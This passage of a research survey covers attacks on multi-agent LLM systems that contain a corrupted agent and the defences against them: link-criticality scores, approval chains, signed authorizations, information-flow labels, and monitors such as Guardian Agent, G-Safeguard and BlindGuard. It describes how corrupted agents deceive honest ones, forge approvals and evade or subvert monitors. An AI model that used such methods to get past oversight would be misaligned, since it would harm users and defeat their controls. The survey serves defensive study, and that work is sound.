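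These figures slightly overstate the advantage of dense layouts, because the attacker rewrites only one link however many the team has. A chain of five agents has four one-way links, so rewriting one cuts off everything upstream. A fully linked team of five has 20. A corrupted agent in that team would control four outgoing links and could send the same lie on each. In a harder test, the attacker rewrote three links and knew which two others the defenders were watching. The fully linked team still went wrong only about 7 percent of the time, which suggests that its advantage does not come only from the attacker controlling a smaller share of the links.

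#### Finding the critical links before an attack

Li and colleagues propose a score for ranking the links without attacking the system. It averages eight measures. For each one, they rank the links from 0 to 1, with higher values meaning more risk:

MESA(e) = (r₁(e) + r₂(e) + … + r₈(e)) / 8

Here e is a link and r₁ to r₈ are its ranks. Six of the measures come from the communication graph. They include the share of shortest routes that use the link and whether any other route exists. The other two come from ordinary test runs in which the developer removes the link, or replaces its messages with empty filler, and records how much the system's accuracy falls.

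The highest-scoring 10 percent of links accounted for 34 percent of successful attacks, compared with 17 percent for a tenth chosen using graph measures alone and 15.5 percent for a random tenth. The graph measures were therefore hardly better than guessing, and nearly all the benefit came from testing what the system relied on. For the assistant, the graph shows four identical spokes, but a test run would show that paying an invoice correctly depends on Browser's report and not on Calendar's messages.

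The most damaging links are usually hard for an outsider to reach. In a ring of agents, attacks on links from internal agents such as the supervisor succeeded around 70 percent of the time, but rewriting the messages on those links requires control of an internal agent or of the connection. Links that carry customers' messages or database records are easier to influence, but attacks on them succeeded only 5 to 18 percent of the time. Database records were more dangerous than customers' messages because the other agents treated them as facts.

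Li and colleagues also placed a detector on the top-ranked fifth of the links, where it prevented 32 percent of attacks. It prevented 14 percent on a random fifth and only 34 percent on all links, so choosing the links well saves effort but doesn't make up for a weak detector. The defender also has to keep the attacker from predicting which links are protected. With two links protected and three under attack, the attack success rate in sparse layouts was 9 percent if the attacker targeted the top-ranked links and 58 percent if the attacker knew which links were protected. Drawing the two protected links at random from the top four reduced the 58 percent to 48 percent. The defender has this disadvantage because it moves first in the Stackelberg game, and randomizing only partly reduces it.

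### No layout is safest everywhere

Isolating the effect of layout requires keeping everything else the same. Arora and colleagues come fairly close by building two systems in the LangGraph framework, one with an orchestrator and one without, and running both on GPT-4o. The table shows the share of harmful tasks that each system completed.

| Test | With an orchestrator | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Running harmful code (RedCode) | 53% | 25% |
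| Instructions injected into the user's request (Agent Security Bench) | 76% | 84% |
| Harmful tasks on websites (SafeArena) | 17% | 18% |
| Misuse of tools (AgentHarm) | 19% | 28% |

Removing the orchestrator helped with harmful code, made little difference on websites, and hurt in the other two tests. The three systems with an orchestrator had the same general layout but differed widely, completing between 53 and 84 percent of the harmful code tasks. Details such as how much of the task each worker sees can matter more than the layout. All the agents in these tests were honest, so the results show which systems go along with harmful requests, not which layouts best resist a corrupted agent.

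Which layout is riskiest also depends on the model. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) compared layouts while keeping the agents' roles fixed and their memories private. With Qwen3-VL, the star had the highest harmful-task rate, at 37 percent, compared with 20 to 21 percent for the chain and the fully linked team. With Llama 70B, the fully linked team had the highest rate, at 36 percent, but another layout reached 35 percent. With GPT-5.4, the rate never exceeded 3 percent. Layout makes little difference when a model refuses nearly everything harmful, at least when the harm begins with an open request. It might still matter if a corrupted agent disguises its purpose.

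General rankings such as "hierarchies are safest" or "stars are most dangerous" therefore don't hold. The evidence is better for two narrower claims. A corrupted agent that gives orders usually does more damage than one that takes them, so a test that corrupts only the workers will make a system look safer than it is. Extra links help when they give an agent independent information that it uses, but otherwise they mainly give the attacker more routes into the system.

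It is still unclear how much of an orchestrator's power comes from its links and how much from its authority. Yang and colleagues treat the communication graph and the placement of authority as separate features of a system, but note that they often change together. None of these experiments moved a privileged tool from one agent to another while keeping the links, roles and model fixed. That comparison would be the most useful one for a developer deciding where to put the bank transfer tool.

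## Can a system be designed to stay safe with a corrupted agent inside?

A designer can't know which agent an attacker will take over, so a safe design has to limit the damage any of them can do. Four principles from older computer security help achieve this. Each one shifts trust from the agents to other parts of the system, and the design fails if the attacker controls those parts.

### Four principles and what they rely on

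Least privilege means giving each agent only the tools and data its current task needs. Under separation of duties, no agent can complete a sensitive action alone. Independent approval requires someone outside the chain of agents to agree to a potentially harmful action before it happens. Provenance tracking records where each piece of information came from, so software can refuse to act on information from an unreliable source. The table applies each principle to the five-agent assistant.

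| Principle | In the assistant | What has to stay trustworthy | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Bank can pay at most $500, and only when the user has requested a payment | The software that checks permissions, and whoever sets them | Bank pays $500 to the attacker |
| Separation of duties | Bank drafts a payment, and a sixth agent, Approver, releases it | At least one of the two agents, and the software that keeps their tools apart | A corrupted agent deceives the honest one |
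| Independent approval | The user confirms each new account by phone | The user, the phone, and the transfer function that waits for the answer | The user confirms a false account number without checking it |
| Provenance tracking | The transfer function rejects account numbers that come from web pages | The software that attaches the labels, and every source labeled reliable | A corrupted Notes supplies a false number under a reliable label |

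Least privilege is harder to apply to agents than to phone apps. According to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), an agent typically has access to every tool, whether or not the task requires it, and no developer sets its access rules. The user has to set them instead, and may know nothing about security.

*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) adds that an agent's authority should be traceable, through every handoff, to something a person granted. If a corrupted Browser invents a deposit, the user never authorized Planner's order to Bank, so the transfer function can refuse it. But if the user did ask the assistant to pay the invoice, the order is authorized and will pass this check even with a false account number. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* notes that separating privileges limits the worst-case damage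 but doesn't stop an agent from planning harm within its privileges.

Separation of duties can fail when the agents that should check each other rely on each other for information. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) cites an industry analysis for the point that agents, unlike people, can in effect approve their own requests by routing them through one another. If Approver learns about the invoice only from Planner, a corrupted Planner writes both the order and the evidence for it.

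### Letting one model design the system and another attack it

Applying these principles by hand takes judgment, and a designer may overlook a weak point. Nöther and colleagues automated the work with MaMa, an algorithm in which two language models play the designer and the attacker of the formal game. It works as follows:

1. The researchers start an archive with simple designs that already have common safeguards, including least-privilege limits on tools.
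2. The designer model, GPT-5.1, receives a design from the archive and makes one change, such as adding an agent, rewriting an agent's instructions or writing a new tool.
3. The new system runs ten times without an attack, and a judge model rates the quality of its work from 1 to 5.
4. The attacker model, Qwen3-32b, picks one agent and rewrites its instructions. The altered system runs once, and a second judge rates its safety from 1 to 5. The attacker model does this 25 times, using the results of earlier attempts.
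5. The design goes into the archive with its ratings and its five most damaging attacks, which the designer model sees if it revises that design later.
6. After 25 rounds, the design with the highest sum of quality and safety wins.

The algorithm draws the design for step 2 at random but favors good ones. If the archive holds n designs and design i has a total score of rᵢ, the probability of drawing it is

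Pᵢ = λ/n + (1 − λ) × exp(γ(rᵢ − r_max)) / Σⱼ exp(γ(rⱼ − r_max))

Here r_max is the best score so far. The first term gives every design some chance of being picked, and the second gives designs with higher scores a better chance. The researchers set λ to 0.3 and γ to 3. With two designs that score 8 and 7, the search picks the better one 82 percent of the time and the other 18 percent, so it can still return to a design that looked worse at first.

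Each design needs 35 runs, so 25 rounds take 875 runs per task. Those runs took between two and almost five days on a server with two high-end graphics processors. Fees for OpenAI's models totaled about $72 across all experiments.

#### Results against one corrupted agent

The first three columns of numbers are safety ratings, averaged over the five lowest-scoring of 25 runs or attacks. The last two columns are success rates for targeted attacks, in which the researchers choose the harmful action and the agent that must carry it out.

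| Task | Initial design, no attack | Initial design, attacked | Redesigned, attacked | Targeted attacks, standard safeguards | Targeted attacks, redesigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 4.89 | 1.66 | 3.81 | 56% | 17% |
| Personal assistant | 4.31 | 1.53 | 3.75 | 39% | 15% |
| Financial articles | 4.29 | 2.46 | 4.26 | 9% | 5% |
| Code generation | 4.65 | 3.20 | 4.63 | 47% | 25% |

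For travel planning, a rating of 1 means possible real-world harm, such as a trip with extremely dangerous activities. A 3 means minor harm, such as an unwanted ticket, and a 4 means an annoyance. The redesign therefore reduced the typical strong attack from a serious threat to roughly an annoyance. However, the average over five attacks can be close to 4 even when one of them could cause real-world harm, since ratings of 5, 5, 5, 3 and 1 average 3.8.

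The initial design already limited each agent's tools but was still rated 1.66 under attack, so least privilege alone was not enough against an agent that could misuse its own tools or persuade other agents to use theirs.

The targeted attacks are a useful check on the ratings because a fixed rule, not a judge model, decides whether the harmful action took place. They also differ from the attacks used in developing the design, in which the attacker model chose its own goal. The redesigned systems did much better than those with standard safeguards on three of the four tasks, and better than systems with guardian agents that intercept suspicious messages. In code generation, one in four targeted attacks still worked.

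#### One agent instructs, another drafts, a third approves

The best designs often require at least three agents for a sensitive action: one to request it, a second to draft it, and a third to approve it. Agents also watch each other and try to repair damage. For instance, if one sends spam, others may send an apology.

In the redesigned assistant, Planner would order a payment, Bank would draft it, and Approver would release it. A corrupted Planner has to persuade both Bank and Approver. A corrupted Bank can draft any payment but has to get it past Approver, and a corrupted Approver can't release a payment until Bank drafts one. Whichever agent is corrupted, the attacker therefore needs at least one honest agent's cooperation to move money. In the original assistant, a corrupted Bank could move money without it.

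This protection is strongest when software enforces the sequence. The designer model can write tools that hold an action until an approval appears in a shared scratchpad, and the attacker in this threat model can't change tools. If the design only instructs Bank to wait for approval, a corrupted Bank can ignore the instruction. A corrupted agent that can write to the scratchpad might also forge the approval.

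#### More attackers, other models and other attacks

Nöther and colleagues then let the attacker control more agents. Most systems designed against one corrupted agent stayed safe with up to three. Safety often fell steeply beyond about three, though a figure caption in the paper puts the drop after four. By then, the attacker could control more than half of the agents.

Designing against one corrupted agent barely reduced quality, but designing against three reduced it a lot, most of all in the personal assistant. Safety rose from 3.8 to 4.0 in travel planning and from 4.0 to 4.2 in the personal assistant, but fell from 4.6 to 4.0 in code generation. These results only partly support the paper's conclusion that designing against more attackers makes systems safer. One possible reason for the mixed results is that the researchers tested each design against as many corrupted agents as it was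 meant to withstand.

The designs also worked when the researchers changed the models. Average safety under attack ranged from 3.73 to 4.93 across four agent models and two attacker models. Both attacker models, Qwen3-32b and Gemma3-27b, are small open models, far weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the results provide little evidence about how the designs would perform against a more capable attacker.

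In code generation, the redesign barely helped against instructions hidden in tool outputs. Three-way approval helps little if all three agents accept the same poisoned text.

### Why surviving 25 attacks is not a guarantee

Suppose each attack that the attacker model proposes has probability p of causing serious harm, independently of the others. The probability that all 25 fail is

(1 − p)^25

At p = 5 percent, 28 percent of systems with such a weakness would pass the test. At p = 1 percent, 78 percent would pass, yet an attacker who could make 300 attempts would have a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

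If 25 attacks in a row fail, that is good evidence that the attack success rate p is below about 11 percent, because a higher rate would produce such a run less than 5 percent of the time. By the same reasoning, it would take about 300 failed attacks in a row to show that p is below 1 percent.

These figures apply only to the attacker used in the test, Qwen3-32b. It learns from its failures, so its 25 attempts probably reveal more than 25 independent ones would, but a stronger attacker could still find worse attacks.

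### Enforcing limits outside the models

A rule in ordinary software can give a firmer assurance, but about a narrower claim. If the code limits a transfer function to $500, no message between agents can make it pay more. An instruction to a model gives a much weaker assurance. When Jing told three models to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, they still let through roughly three-quarters of the dangerous operations.

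Jing therefore separated the agent that plans from a gate that applies fixed rules, a component that executes approved actions, and an auditor that reviews the log. Each approval works once, and only for the exact file the gate inspected. An early version checked the stated intention instead, so an attacker could get approval and then swap the file. The full system cut the attack success rate from nearly 100% to well under 10%, but it also blocked about one in nine harmless tasks. Much of the improvement came from a sandbox, which restricts what a program can access on the computer. The threat model excludes collusion between agents.

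#### A corrupted approver that can't cause harm

Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, tested what happens when the approving agent is corrupted. Their pipeline has a supervisor, a researcher, a validator that approves actions, and an executor that performs them. They replaced the validator with a routine that approves everything. Without further checks, the executor carried out every unsafe action. When the executor also had to consult software outside the models, it carried out none.

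The software checked for a signed token that tied the approval to the task, and it compared the action with a written policy. The policy check alone stopped every unsafe action. The token check alone stopped none, because the attacker held the signing key and could produce valid signatures for approvals of unsafe actions.

The policy rejected none of the legitimate tasks, but this was an easy test because the researchers wrote both the policy and the 60 tasks, and the two agreed on every task. This kind of policy checks only the type of action and the data or resources it touches. If "pay an invoice" is permitted, the policy can't distinguish a payment to the attacker's account from one to the electrician's.

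An honest validator disrupted legitimate tasks more than the policy did. It rejected 49 percent of them when a retrieved document contained a forged approval. Using a model to remove such claims beforehand lowered this to 7 percent.

#### How many approvals would an attacker need?

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, offer a way to count. They define the authority cut of an action x as the size of the smallest group whose signatures are enough to authorize it:

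κ(x) = min |Q| over all groups Q that can authorize x

κ is 1 if one signature is enough to authorize a payment, and 2 if any two of three signers can authorize it together. With κ at 2, an attacker who controls one signer can't produce a valid approval, provided that each signer has a separate key and honest signers never sign false claims. But in the assistant, if Planner and Notes both believe a false account number reported by a corrupted Browser, both will sign, and the attacker gets a valid approval without controlling any signer.

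In tests with invalid approvals, the models Nemotron 3 Super and Llama 4 Maverick requested the protected action in slightly more than half of the trials. The tool checked the signatures itself and blocked every request. In a separate test, a false claim with enough signatures from corrupted signers could pass, because the tool cannot tell whether a properly signed claim is true.

#### Protecting what the user asked for

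Signatures can also preserve the user's instructions as agents hand work to one another. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests a system in which the orchestrator records each requirement as a word-for-word quotation and a condition that software can check. Ordinary code signs the list of requirements and later checks the final decision against it. With the small model Qwen3-8B, this cut unsafe decisions under attack from 69.4 to 9.0 percent. The attacks included altering messages in transit and telling the last agent to treat a requirement as optional.

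The orchestrator is the weak point. One malicious line that reached it before signing raised the share of unsafe decisions to between 37.5 and 97.2 percent, depending on the model. A further check on the list blocked all of these attacks but also refused 11 to 46 percent of harmless requests. On a second model, gpt-oss-20b, the signed lists themselves reduced the share of tasks that the system completed correctly by almost 29 percentage points.

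For the electrician's invoice, this method protects the instruction to pay but not the account number, because the user never mentioned one.

### Following information from source to action

Information-flow control is a strict form of provenance tracking. Software attaches a label to each piece of data, and anything an agent produces after reading that data gets the label too. A rule can then keep data with certain labels from reaching certain tools.

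*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind called SEAgent. SEAgent keeps a graph of which agents and tools have passed information to which others. One of its rules forbids any path from an untrusted agent to a sensitive tool, however many honest agents lie in between. In the paper's example, a third-party search agent asks a smart-lock agent to open the front door. The lock agent tries to comply, but the rule blocks it.

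SEAgent stopped every attack in two benchmarks of injected instructions, but the front door test is the only one with a corrupted agent that the paper describes in detail. The rule worked in that test because someone had already labeled the search agent untrusted. A worst-case attacker would take over a trusted agent instead. Labeling all agents untrusted would not solve this, because the rule would then always block every sensitive tool.

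It is also uncertain how often SEAgent would wrongly flag harmless tasks in multi-agent systems. With a single agent, it wrongly flagged at most about 5 percent of harmless tasks. Ji and colleagues measured time and token use in their multi-agent tests but did not enforce the rules, so they could not measure false alarms.

#### When labels spread too far

Suppose Browser reads a web page and reports to Planner. Planner now carries the label "from the web", and so does everything it later sends to Bank. Researchers call this spread label creep, and under a strict rule it would stop Bank from paying even a regular bill.

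In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) measured how a sensitive label spreads in a simulation without language models. Five agents worked through tasks of 20 tool calls, some of which introduced the label. When four calls introduced it, the label reached about 5 percentage points more of the tool calls in a star-shaped layout than in a layout with direct links between all agents. In a star, the central agent relays everything and so collects every agent's labels.

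No layout eliminated label creep, but adding agents reduced it, as did putting all the sensitive tools in a few agents. In a fully linked system, however, adding agents also increases the number of links to monitor, from 10 with five agents to 190 with twenty. The second result supports keeping the assistant's financial tools with Bank, but that also makes Bank a better target, which is a reason to separate duties by dividing the tools among agents.

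The alternative is to remove the label from some information safely. In *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026), a temporary copy of the agent reads untrusted text and returns only an answer in a fixed format, so the main agent never sees the text. No attacks succeeded in 1,320 protected runs, and the agents kept 64 to 91 percent utility. A fixed format keeps out hidden commands, but it can't keep out a false account number, which has the same format as a real one.

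#### What stricter tracking costs

Garby and Gordon (2026) went further in *The LLMbda Calculus*, giving a computer-checked proof that their software tracks labels correctly. On a banking benchmark, attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs. CaMeL, an earlier system, keeps the model that plans away from the model that reads untrusted text, and turning on its policy checks halves its utility. Garby and Gordon's agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with those checks off.

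Other systems depend on a model for part of the enforcement. FlowSeal, from *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), uses a model to look for private data, but the model can miss data that has been paraphrased. FlowSeal adds only 1.7 cents per run but makes runs 37 percent slower. *SafeFlow* (2026) applies fixed rules to a graph of the agents' work, but a model supplies some of the evidence in that graph. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes ControlValve, in which a model writes the rules before the task begins. If it makes them too loose, the gap remains until the task ends.

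Even a well-enforced plan can use false data. In a test by Ji and colleagues, a homeowner asked CaMeL to grant house access to a daughter whose ID was in a recent message. An attacker had added a different ID to the message, so CaMeL followed the correct steps but gave the attacker access. The electrician's invoice poses the same problem because the user does want to pay it, and only the account number is wrong.

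To catch that, the transfer function needs either to check the account number against a second source that the attacker can't write to, or to get the user's approval. Approval helps only if the user has something to check. A request to confirm "payment to the electrician" would look normal in an attack, so it should also show the account number, show that the number came from a web page, and include a warning that it differs from last year's.

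## Can corrupted agents be found and the damage undone?

Safeguards built into a system's design can fail, so an operator also needs a way to detect a corrupted agent while the system is running. A separate agent can read the messages, the agents can check one another, or a detector can compare all the agents' messages and look for one that differs from the rest. The operator also needs to undo any damage. By the time the corrupted agent is found, the false account number it supplied may be in the notes file, and the money may be in the attacker's account.

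### A monitor that reads the messages

In BAD-ACTS, Nöther and colleagues added a Guardian Agent, which intercepts the messages between agents and ends the run if it classifies an agent as acting against the user. The table shows how much this reduced the attack success rate. The last column assumes the reductions apply to the benchmark's headline rates.

| Model | Rate without the Guardian | Relative reduction | Implied rate with the Guardian |
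|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo | 59% | 63% | 22% |
| Llama-70b | 82% | 55% | 37% |
| Command-R | 49% | 30% | 34% |
| GPT-4.1 | 76% | 27% | 55% |

With GPT-4.1, more than half of the attacks would still succeed. The Guardian reduced attack success in the debate by only 10 to 33 percent, depending on the model. Debaters are supposed to make contested claims, so dishonesty is probably harder to spot.

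The Guardian did not noticeably harm normal work. Across 500 runs per system with no attacker, a judge model rated quality at an average of 3.67 out of 5 with the Guardian and 3.56 without it. But an average can hide occasional false alarms. If the Guardian wrongly ended 2 percent of runs, and each of those scored 1 instead of about 3.6, the average would fall by only 0.05.

Even when the Guardian's alarm is right, ending the run lets an attacker succeed if their only goal is to stop the assistant from working. *SentinelAgent* (2025) proposes an overseer that can intervene according to a security policy. The overseer also uses a graph of the agents' interactions to look for attacks spread over several agents.

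### Agents that check one another

Huang and colleagues tested two ways of correcting a faulty agent's mistakes. The Challenger adds a passage to every agent's instructions that lets the agent dispute messages from the others. The Inspector is an additional agent that intercepts every message and corrects any errors it finds.

Together, the two corrections recovered up to 96.4 percent of the performance lost to a faulty agent, but that figure comes from one kind of fault in one system, Self-collaboration. In that system, an analyst, a coder and a tester work in sequence. It solved 76.2 percent of programming problems without a fault and 43.3 percent after AutoTransform had rewritten the coder's instructions. With both corrections it solved 75.0 percent, regaining 31.7 of the 32.9 lost points. When AutoInject altered the coder's messages instead, the corrections recovered 93 percent of the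 loss. Huang and colleagues tested the corrections only on programming, and on only one other system, Camel.

Programming suits this kind of checking, because any agent that can write code can also look for a bug. *INFA-Guard* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested the two methods against agents that argue for a wrong answer to common-sense questions, and they did less well. With GPT-4o-mini, the share of agents giving malicious or wrong answers fell from 59 to 27 percent with the Inspector and to 46 percent with the Challenger. With the larger Qwen3-235B, it fell only from 79 to 76 percent with the Inspector and to 73 percent with the Challenger. When the attacker had planted false records in an agent's memory, the Challenger raised the share on Qwen3 from 44 to 54 percent, perhaps because agents told to dispute messages also dispute true ones.

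### How a graph-based detector works

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Safeguard*, look for corrupted agents in the communication graph. Their detector runs after each round of discussion:

1. An embedding model turns each message into a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
2. The software builds a graph. Each agent gets a vector based on everything it has written so far, and each link gets one based on the messages sent along it.
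3. A graph neural network updates each agent's vector using the vectors of the agents that write to it and of the links they use. After several updates, the vector also reflects agents several links away.
4. A classifier turns each agent's final vector into a probability that the agent is under attack.
5. The software removes the outgoing links of every agent it flags, so nobody receives their messages in the next round.

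If hᵢ is the vector of agent i and eᵢⱼ is the vector of the link from agent j to agent i, one update in step 3 is

hᵢ ← COMB(hᵢ, AGGR{ψ(hⱼ, eᵢⱼ) for every agent j that writes to i})

Here ψ merges a neighbor's vector with the vector of its link to agent i, AGGR pools the results over all neighbors, and COMB combines the pooled result with the network's existing representation of agent i. If Browser tells Planner that the electrician wants a deposit, the message changes Browser's vector and the vector of its link to Planner. The detector then checks whether the result resembles the attacks in its training data.

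That training needs examples in which the attackers are known. Wang and colleagues created such examples by running groups of agents on GPT-4o-mini and instructing some of the agents to spread false information.

In one test, groups running on DeepSeek-V3 answered common-sense questions in a star-shaped layout. Before any discussion, 25 percent of the agents gave malicious or wrong answers. After three rounds, the share was 74 percent without the detector and 29 percent with it. The detector also transferred well to groups larger than the eight-agent ones it was trained on, reducing the share in a group of 65 from 51 to 12 percent.

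With Claude 3.5 Haiku, however, attacks through tools succeeded 3 to 8 percentage points more often with the detector than without it in all four layouts. The detector may have cut off honest agents whose messages would have helped the others resist. It also can't stop a payment that Bank makes during a round, because it runs at the end of the round. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some agents are already compromised by the time the detector identifies an attacker.

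#### Training without examples of attacks

A developer rarely has labeled examples of the next attack. Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BlindGuard*, therefore train a detector on normal runs only. They create artificial anomalies by adding random noise to some agents' vectors, and train the detector to place normal agents close together and noisy ones far away. At run time, each agent's anomaly score depends on how little it resembles the group:

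s(i) = −(1/N) × [sim(i, 1) + sim(i, 2) + … + sim(i, N)]

N is the number of agents, and sim is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. Suppose the similarity is 0.9 between any two honest agents and 0.1 between an honest agent and a corrupted one. In a group of five with one corrupted agent, the honest agents score −0.76 and the corrupted one scores −0.28, so it stands out. If three of the five are corrupted and have a similarity of 0.9 to one another, the corrupted agents score −0.60 and the two honest agents score −0.44, so the detector would flag the honest ones.

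The next table compares the two detectors' average AUC over four layouts, for attacks that plant false records in agents' memories. AUC is the probability that a detector ranks a random corrupted agent as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 50 percent is no better than guessing.

| Detector | AUC | Agents with malicious or wrong answers after three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 25% |
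| G-Safeguard, trained on this kind of attack | 95% | 5% |
| G-Safeguard, trained on a different kind | 61% | 15% |
| BlindGuard, trained on normal runs (two tests) | 75–76% | 8–9% |

G-Safeguard is clearly better when the developer has predicted the attack, and BlindGuard is better otherwise. A worst-case attacker would choose an attack the developer has not predicted.

In their main tests of BlindGuard, Miao and colleagues corrupted exactly three agents and set the detector to flag three. The newer detector in *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) also flags a fixed three. A real operator would not know how many agents are corrupted. Usually none are, and this rule would then cut off three honest agents. When BlindGuard instead flagged every agent above a fixed score, it did at least as well as when it flagged three in five of eight comparisons, and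 5 to 6 points worse in the other three.

Most of these tests also had all the agents answer the same question. In the five-agent assistant, Browser's and Calendar's reports differ even when both agents are honest, so differing from the other agents is a weaker sign of corruption.

#### Agents that the attacker has persuaded

INFA-Guard adds a category for infected agents, honest agents that answered correctly at first and then adopted the attacker's answer. It estimates each agent's probability of being an attacker and its probability of being infected. An infection has to come from a neighbor, so the detector re-evaluates the classification if an apparently infected agent has no suspicious neighbors. INFA-Guard replaces attackers with copies of the agent it rates safest, and a language model removes harmful content from infected agents' replies.

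In a preliminary experiment, Zhou and colleagues compared dealing only with the attackers to dealing with infected agents as well. After three rounds, the attack success rate was 11 percent higher for memory attacks and 30 percent higher for tool attacks when only the attackers were dealt with. In the main comparison on GPT-4o-mini, tool attacks succeeded 68 percent of the time without a defense, 13 percent with G-Safeguard and 2 percent with INFA-Guard. Like G-Safeguard, INFA-Guard needs labeled training data, and it must observe one round of discussion before it can act.

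Its replacement step copies the safe agent's role, memory and tools along with its model. That works if the agents are interchangeable, but if the assistant replaced Browser with a copy of Calendar, no agent could read the web.

### How often would the alarm be false?

A monitor with few false alarms per message can still stop many harmless runs. If it wrongly flags 1 percent of messages, independently of each other, and ends the run at the first alarm, it stops about 39 percent of harmless 50-message runs (1 − 0.99^50).

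Attacks are also rare, so most alarms may be false. Suppose one run in 1,000 is under attack, and a monitor catches 90 percent of attacks but also flags 2 percent of harmless runs. In 1,000 runs, it would raise an average of about 20 false alarms and 0.9 true ones. Only about one alarm in 23 would be real, so an operator may well stop checking them.

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) tested detectors that look for prompt injection in the outputs of agents' tools, and found that the share of harmless outputs they flagged ranged from none to more than 90 percent. On one benchmark, ProtectAI v2 flagged 30 percent of harmless outputs and would have stopped 69 percent of the harmless tasks, though it flagged only 0.5 percent of ordinary web pages. A developer therefore has to measure false alarms on the system's own traffic. A low false alarm rate on its own doesn't show that a detector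 works, because one that never flags anything would have a rate of zero.

Honest agents also make many errors that an anomaly detector could flag. In *MAADBench*, Ma, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) recorded teams of agents running on five models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, with no attacker present. About one action in five was wrong. The 25 detection methods they tested relied heavily on labeled examples and worked better with some models than with others. Errors that set off a chain of later ones were among the hardest to detect, although they are the ones an operator most needs to catch. *CatchBench* (2026) notes that evaluations of G-Safeguard and similar graph detectors focus on attacks rather than on failures that no attacker caused, such as the use of outdated data. These evaluations therefore give little idea of how often a detector would cut off an honest agent for such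 a failure.

### Attackers who adapt, and monitors they control

An attacker who knows how a detector works can try to evade it. Miao and colleagues tested one simple evasion attack, and BlindGuard did about as well as before, with an AUC of 76 to 84 percent. However, the attacker did not refine its messages against the detector over many attempts, so the test provides little evidence about how BlindGuard would do against a more determined attacker. Results against attackers that ignore the detector are best treated as an upper limit on the protection it gives.

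Some lies, such as a false account number, leave nothing unusual in the text. *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) instead looks for corruption in the model's internal activations, and tests this on attacks that copy the format and style of harmless requests. This requires access to those activations, which developers don't have for closed models or agents that someone else runs.

Attackers can also target the monitor. The Guardian and the Inspector are language models that read everything a corrupted agent writes, so malicious instructions can reach them. G-Safeguard's classifier doesn't follow instructions, but its inputs still depend on text the attacker writes.

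The harm a corrupted monitor can do depends on its powers. A corrupted Guardian can end harmless runs or ignore real attacks, while a corrupted Inspector can rewrite any message, including the account number that an honest Planner sends to Bank. The Inspector is therefore more dangerous than most of the agents it inspects. With ε = 2, an attacker could take over both Browser and the monitor, leaving the user with no more protection than before. A central monitor also collects sensitive information in one place. Yang and colleagues found little direct evidence on attacks against the monitoring itself.

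### Five questions to ask about a defense

Yang and colleagues suggest judging a defense by the attack path it blocks, what it can observe, when and how it intervenes, what it has to trust, and what can be recovered if it fails. The table applies these questions to the assistant with a Guardian Agent added. The attacker controls Browser, which reports that the electrician wants a deposit.

| Question | Answer for the Guardian Agent |
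|---|---|
| Which path does it block? | Persuasion by message, from Browser through Planner to Bank |
| What can it observe? | The messages, but not the web page, so it can't check whether the electrician asked for a deposit |
| When does it intervene? | When it recognizes the deception, which prevents the theft only if Bank has not yet paid |
| What does it trust? | The Guardian's own model and instructions, and the software that passes it every message |
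| What can be recovered? | Nothing, because ending the run doesn't reverse a payment or correct a saved note |

The first answer leaves a gap because a corrupted Bank can pay the attacker without first sending a suspicious message to persuade another agent. In the simulated personal assistant, the Guardian reduced attack success by 55 percent with Llama-70b and 36 percent with GPT-4.1, but those tests left out corrupted agents that could perform the harmful action themselves. Requiring the user to approve each new account before the Bank pays it would close much of the gap.

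### Why removing the agent is not enough

Suppose the operator discovers that an attacker has controlled Browser for three weeks, and replaces it. This stops new false reports, but the old ones have already had effects. Yang and colleagues call replacing the agent "containment" and distinguish it from "recovery", which has to deal with everything the corrupted agent has influenced.

| What Browser affected | What remains after its removal | What repair requires |
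|---|---|---|
| Memory | Notes still holds the false account number | Correcting every entry based on Browser's reports |
| Files | Saved summaries and spreadsheets repeat the number | Restoring or rechecking each file and its copies |
| Credentials | The attacker may have copied a password that Browser handled | Canceling the password and issuing a new one |
| Authority | Bank may have standing permission to pay the false account, and newer agents may have inherited it | Withdrawing the permission wherever it has spread |
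| Decisions | The payment has gone out, and any vote based on Browser's report still counts | Asking the bank to reverse the payment, and voting again without the report |

The simplest repair is to restore a backup, but the operator has to know when the attack began. Restoring a backup from three weeks ago removes the false entries added since then, along with three weeks of genuine ones. If the attack began four weeks ago, the backup may contain false entries too.

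A more selective repair needs a record of which information each entry, file and decision was based on. Searching the notes for the false number will find exact copies, but not a sentence saying that the electrician changed banks in March. That sentence could lead Planner to accept the same false number again next year. Provenance labels, which also help block bad payments, would let the operator find such sentences. If the software didn't attach the labels at the time, nobody can reliably reconstruct them later.

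The order of repairs also matters. The operator should cancel credentials and permissions first, because the attacker can keep using them while the operator cleans the notes. If Browser spread a self-copying instruction, the operator also has to clean the other agents before starting the new Browser. Finally, the operator has to check that the system is safe again, for instance by comparing the account number it would now use with the one on an old paper invoice.

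Yang and colleagues found that studies evaluate recovery less directly than prevention or containment. Of the 44 evaluation studies they examined, 20 recorded full traces of the agents' runs, but only one of those 20 also reported an explicit graph of which events depended on which. Forty-two of the 44 kept the same agents in the system throughout, so they provide little evidence on how to withdraw an agent's access.

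INFA-Guard shows some recovery within a conversation. During attacks through tools, the share of tasks in which most agents resisted rose from 91.3 to 98.3 percent over three rounds as the software replaced attackers and corrected replies. But it doesn't correct stored data, so a false number that Notes had already saved would remain.

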